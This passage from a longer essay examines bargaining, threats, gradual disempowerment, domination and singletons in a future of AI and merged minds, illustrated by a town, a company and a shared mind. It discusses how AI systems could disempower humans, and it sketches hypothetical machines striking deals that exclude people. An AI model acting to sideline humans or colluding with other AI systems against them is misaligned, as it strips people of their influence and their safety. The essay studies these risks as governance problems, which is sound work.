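The bargain above divides a fixed total, but people who want different things can often make the total larger. If the warehouse and the farms split 100 units of water, each can use 50. If all the water cools the warehouse first and then flows to the fields, with 10 units evaporating on the way, the warehouse can use 100 and the farms 90. Both gain without changing their minds about how to live. Moorhouse and MacAskill call something that serves two sets of values at once a "hybrid good". One of their examples is a society whose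 members are both very blissful and very wise, which could satisfy people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom.

Groups can also divide resources according to what each cares about. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that people with ordinary moral views keep the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, take every other galaxy within reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they hoped for. Groups might also trade because one wants resources sooner or minds risk less. Even a small minority can do well by trading. A multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait could end up with most of them, despite having a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most of their owners care more about money. Similarly, a few people who cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay everyone else to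 treat those minds well, if doing so was cheap. Superintelligent advisers could find these deals and draw up contracts that nobody could break.

Similar values don't necessarily make trade easier. In another of their examples, Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but they worship different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie and Bob each have more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from a deal with each other. So two shared minds that each wanted the whole valley for a slightly different kind of bliss might get on worse with each other than with the farmers.

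Trade also depends on people's wants having some limit. It is easy to satisfy someone who wants a house and an orchard, but not someone who values her second thousand galaxies as much as her first. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect more people to have unlimited wants once they are rich enough to have met all their others. Some might collect galaxies as a hobby, or want bigger works of art than a rival's. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that Nash bargaining today might give people most of what they want, but the same bargaining later, among the very rich, might not.

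### Threats and bans

Threats work by making the other side's fallback worse. Suppose the shared mind can get 80 alone and threatens to poison the farmers' wells if they refuse to sign, which would leave them at −20. The formula now gives the shared mind 100 and the farmers nothing. The farmers lose the 10 units they would have had without the threat, but signing is still their best choice.

People who care about others are easier to threaten. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can demand his money by threatening to mistreat a great many animals. They add that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats. Such people could lose most of what they have even if nobody carried out a threat. And if suffering matters more than happiness, carrying out a few threats could cancel much of the good in an otherwise excellent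 future.

Many human threats fail because the person making them would gain nothing by carrying them out, and both sides know it. Merged minds might not have this difficulty. The device that lets a husband lock in his loyalty for twenty years would also let a blackmailer commit himself to carrying out his threat. The researcher Tobias Baumann has suggested a defence that also relies on self-modification. An agent that cares about animal suffering, for example, could give itself an equally strong aversion to the destruction of a particular worthless object. A blackmailer would then have as much to gain by threatening the object as by threatening animals. The agent might still give in, but if it refused, the object would be destroyed and no animal would suffer.

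A law against threats would be better, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it unclear whether every group would accept an effective one, or whether it would last. Groups that expect to profit from threats have a reason to oppose such a law and may be strong enough to defeat it.

Concentrated power makes moral trade less useful, because if a few people own everything, fewer values have anyone to bargain for them. Majorities can also ban things that a minority values highly. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a Forethought summary, MacAskill notes that most rich countries have banned MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters could regard these as the best goods money can buy. A town of independent-minded farmers could likewise outlaw shared minds without noticing that it had destroyed anything of value.

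### When institutions stop needing people

Most people today have some bargaining power because governments and companies need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need keeps institutions serving people's interests at least as much as elections do. States depend on their citizens for taxes, work, military service and everyday obedience. They have often funded schools or extended political rights to get skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and the same could happen to any government if machines did most of the work.

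The same thing could happen to the company in the town. Suppose 80 per cent of its income comes from residents' fees. If half the residents cancelled in protest, it would lose 40 per cent of its income and would probably give in. Ten years later it might earn most of its money by selling computing power to other machines, with only 5 per cent coming from residents. The same protest would then cost it 2.5 per cent of its income. The residents would still have all their rights but very little influence.

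Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this decline. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may get richer, while machines make more and more of the decisions. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways livelier than ever but have little influence on the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because machines outbid them for land and energy.

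*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep their votes and formal authority after real power has moved elsewhere. As they delegate more decisions, they lose the skills to challenge them, which makes further delegation look sensible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the question of whether people still have practical options for contesting or replacing the systems they depend on. The town could apply this test by asking whether it could dismiss the company and still run the water pumps the next day.

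A guaranteed income, such as the one James Hughes proposes, would keep people fed but wouldn't restore their influence, because they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the government, which then needs some other reason to serve people's interests.

Merging might slow the decline if the machine can't work without its human partner. But *Who's in Charge?* raises the possibility that teams of people and AI systems will outcompete people working alone even when the teams' output drifts away from human values. Merged people could then keep their jobs while their human part had less and less influence on the results. Unmerged people would lose both their influence and their jobs.

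*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that these scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because AI needs chips, power stations and a fairly orderly society, and people abandoned by their institutions might not keep supplying them. A smaller share of power also isn't always a loss. A reader replying to Carlsmith's essay pointed out that each person has less relative power in a world of 8 billion people than in one of 800 million, but is probably no worse off. It may matter more whether the newcomers trade with everyone else and live under the same laws.

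Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing the revenue that AI generates, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. Any limit means giving up something valuable, so companies have a reason to evade it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind others. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

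### The kind master

Even if the company never takes advantage of its position, people under its power would be unfree by the standard the philosopher Philip Pettit sets out in *Republicanism* (1997). He gives the example of a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. If freedom means only that nobody interferes, the slave is free. Pettit thinks this is plainly wrong, because the slave does what he likes only with his master's permission. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in one's choices.

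The company dominates the residents with implants if it could change their moods tonight and no court, competitor or customer could stop it, even if the residents are healthy, content and grateful for every update. This would probably affect how they behave. A resident might tone down a complaint, and the council might decide against inviting a critic to speak, although the company had never asked for either. Hume described the creatures in his example similarly, with "our compassion and kindness the only check" on what people did to them.

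One person can interfere with another without dominating them. In one of Pettit's later examples, a man gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and asks her to return it only if he gives a day's notice. When she refuses him a drink that evening, she interferes with his choice, but on terms he set and can change. An implant that blocked gambling sites at its owner's request would be similar. If a company decided what to block, it would dominate the owner through the implant, even if the list of sites were the same.

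Pettit considers two remedies, which are to give people enough power to defend themselves or to have a constitution restrain whoever is strong. The first requires the rough equality that merging threatens, and the second requires a court that can understand what a superior mind has done and enforce a ruling against it. The town could make restraint easier by dividing control over updates. If installing an update required separate keys from the company, an elected board and an outside tester, the board members could block it without being as clever as the people who wrote it. They could still be talked into handing over their key, and the experiments on persuasion suggest that this is a serious risk.

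Some philosophers think Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. Thomas Simpson (2017) argues that a large enough group could always unite to overpower any individual, and any court that protected her, so everyone is always dominated. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer prefer to measure a person's freedom partly by how likely others are to interfere. By that measure, the customers of a reliably kind company are almost entirely free. Pettit's supporters can reply that a crowd has no power as a single agent until it organises, whereas the company could act immediately. This reply is reasonable for ordinary crowds but weaker for the shared mind, because the thousand neighbours who form it are already organised.

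### One power or many

A singleton could solve several of these problems. With no rivals, it would have no wars to fight, and it could enforce contracts and punish threats. Bostrom, who introduced the term, allows that a singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI. But it would dominate everyone unless its own institutions restrained it. It might also impose one set of values everywhere, and people who rejected those values would have nowhere to go.

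Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) explains why having many powers might be worse than having one. He considers a future in which uploaded minds compete and copy themselves freely. Those that spend time on music, jokes or friendship may be outcompeted by those that only work. In one of his scenarios, minds replace their own parts with more efficient programs until none of them is conscious. Their society might be richer and more complex than any before it, but nobody would experience it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level, could reliably steer evolution away from such outcomes.

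Small differences in growth would eventually produce large inequalities. Suppose one mind reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another spends a fifth of its earnings on friends and music and grows by 8 per cent. If they start out equal, the first is about six times as large after a century and nearly 10,000 times as large after five centuries. A tax that cut the first mind's growth to 8 per cent would stop the gap from widening, but only if it applied everywhere, because any untaxed territory would eventually outgrow the rest.

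Robin Hanson describes such an economy in detail in his 2016 book, *The Age of Em*. In Kulveit and colleagues' summary, uploads work too fast for anyone else to compete with, and most are short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Kulveit and colleagues also quote a 2024 study of competition between states, in which MacInnes and colleagues write that under such conditions "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

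Competition could also favour some good traits. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who care about future generations save more, and may choose to have more children, so their values could spread even if these people persuaded no one. But patient egoists and fanatics would save just as much.

Carlsmith thinks the fear that AI systems will have the wrong values is partly a problem about the balance of power, because people with different values have long lived together by denying anyone total power. But he warns that spreading power among many parties doesn't guarantee a good result. In his example, a machine that wants only staples and another that wants only thumbtacks might make a deal that excludes humans, who would have nothing to offer. He concludes that goodness needs enough strength to protect itself but doesn't need to rule.

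For this reason, how power is distributed among different values matters more than how many powerful actors there are. The farmers would be no better off with five companies that all ignored them than with one. In *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, an overview of his essays, Carlsmith adds that human ethics already includes norms for living with people whose values differ, such as tolerance and respect for boundaries. He thinks these norms may help prevent conflict between humans and AI systems, as well as among humans, but doubts they are enough to ensure a good future.

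### Would a singleton hold together?

An essay in the magazine Palladium argues that no singleton could last. To control the future, a singleton would have to keep its original values and remain a single agent, and the essay maintains that neither is possible.

Values change as they succeed. According to the essay, liberty, for example, was a clear idea in eighteenth-century America but has since become ambiguous, partly because Americans did so much to put it into practice. If a singleton transformed the world, its values would no longer fit the world it had made. It would also need specialised parts, such as an army, a treasury and research centres. These parts would compete for resources even if they agreed on all ultimate values, and without an outside enemy they would have little reason to stay united. The essay also cites results in mathematical logic, such as Gödel's incompleteness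 theorems, as evidence that no reasoning system can fully predict its own behaviour.

The point about specialised parts is the most persuasive, because it fits what happens in large states and companies. The logical results don't establish the essay's conclusion, because they limit what a system can prove about itself, and a system can be highly reliable without such a proof, as aircraft are. A singleton could also store many copies of its goals and repair any that changed, which no empire has been able to do with its officials. Even if every singleton eventually broke up, one that lasted 10,000 years would have plenty of time to harm the people under it.

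A break-up might not help the farmers anyway. The essay predicts that the successors will fight under "the law of the jungle" and that humans will go extinct if artificial general intelligence works. Its author finds some comfort in the possibility that reality itself is good and will preserve whatever is valuable in people. Anyone who doesn't share this faith has reason to fear both the singleton and its collapse.

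### What each arrangement needs

| Arrangement | Conditions |
|---|---|
| A bargain between unequal sides | The weaker side can still offer or withhold something, and the stronger side loses more by breaking the agreement than it gains |
| Protection out of duty | The stronger side cares about the weaker, and will go on caring after it changes its own mind |
| A singleton | Its subjects can correct it, and it leaves them room to live by different values |
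| Several powers | Some of them need or care about ordinary people, and all of them accept limits on threats and competition |

In the water agreement that began at 50 each, the shared mind could gain 40 by breaking the deal and negotiating a new one, so the penalty for breaking it would have to exceed 40. The council might require the shared mind to leave a large deposit with a bank in another town. The deposit would have to grow whenever the shared mind's fallback improved, and it would be useless if the shared mind became strong enough to take it back.

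A sense of duty could fade without anyone deciding to abandon it. The shared mind might edit itself to think faster and, as a side effect, stop caring about the farmers' troubles. It could guard against this by requiring an outsider's consent for any change to its concern for them, but it would have to set this up while it still cared enough to do so.

The last two arrangements overlap. A singleton that its subjects could correct would probably need separate courts, elected bodies and local governments, each able to refuse orders from the others. Several independent powers that wanted to stop a ruinous race would need one authority to set and enforce limits. In the town, a single council could control the dam and forbid threats while the company, the shared mind and the farmers ran everything else. The council would need enough engineers and police of its own to act against any of the three.

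All of these arrangements are easier to set up before the gap in power becomes large, but institutions tend to be late. Battaglia, Mei and Dumas (2018), in *Systems of Global Governance in the Era of Human-Machine Convergence*, point out that formal rules lag behind the technology they govern because people can judge whether a rule is good only after living with it for some time. The town could therefore start with a temporary agreement and review it every two years, provided the old terms stay in force until both sides accept new ones. The farmers would do best to ask for that condition soon, while the members of the shared mind still have bodies and eat what the farms grow.
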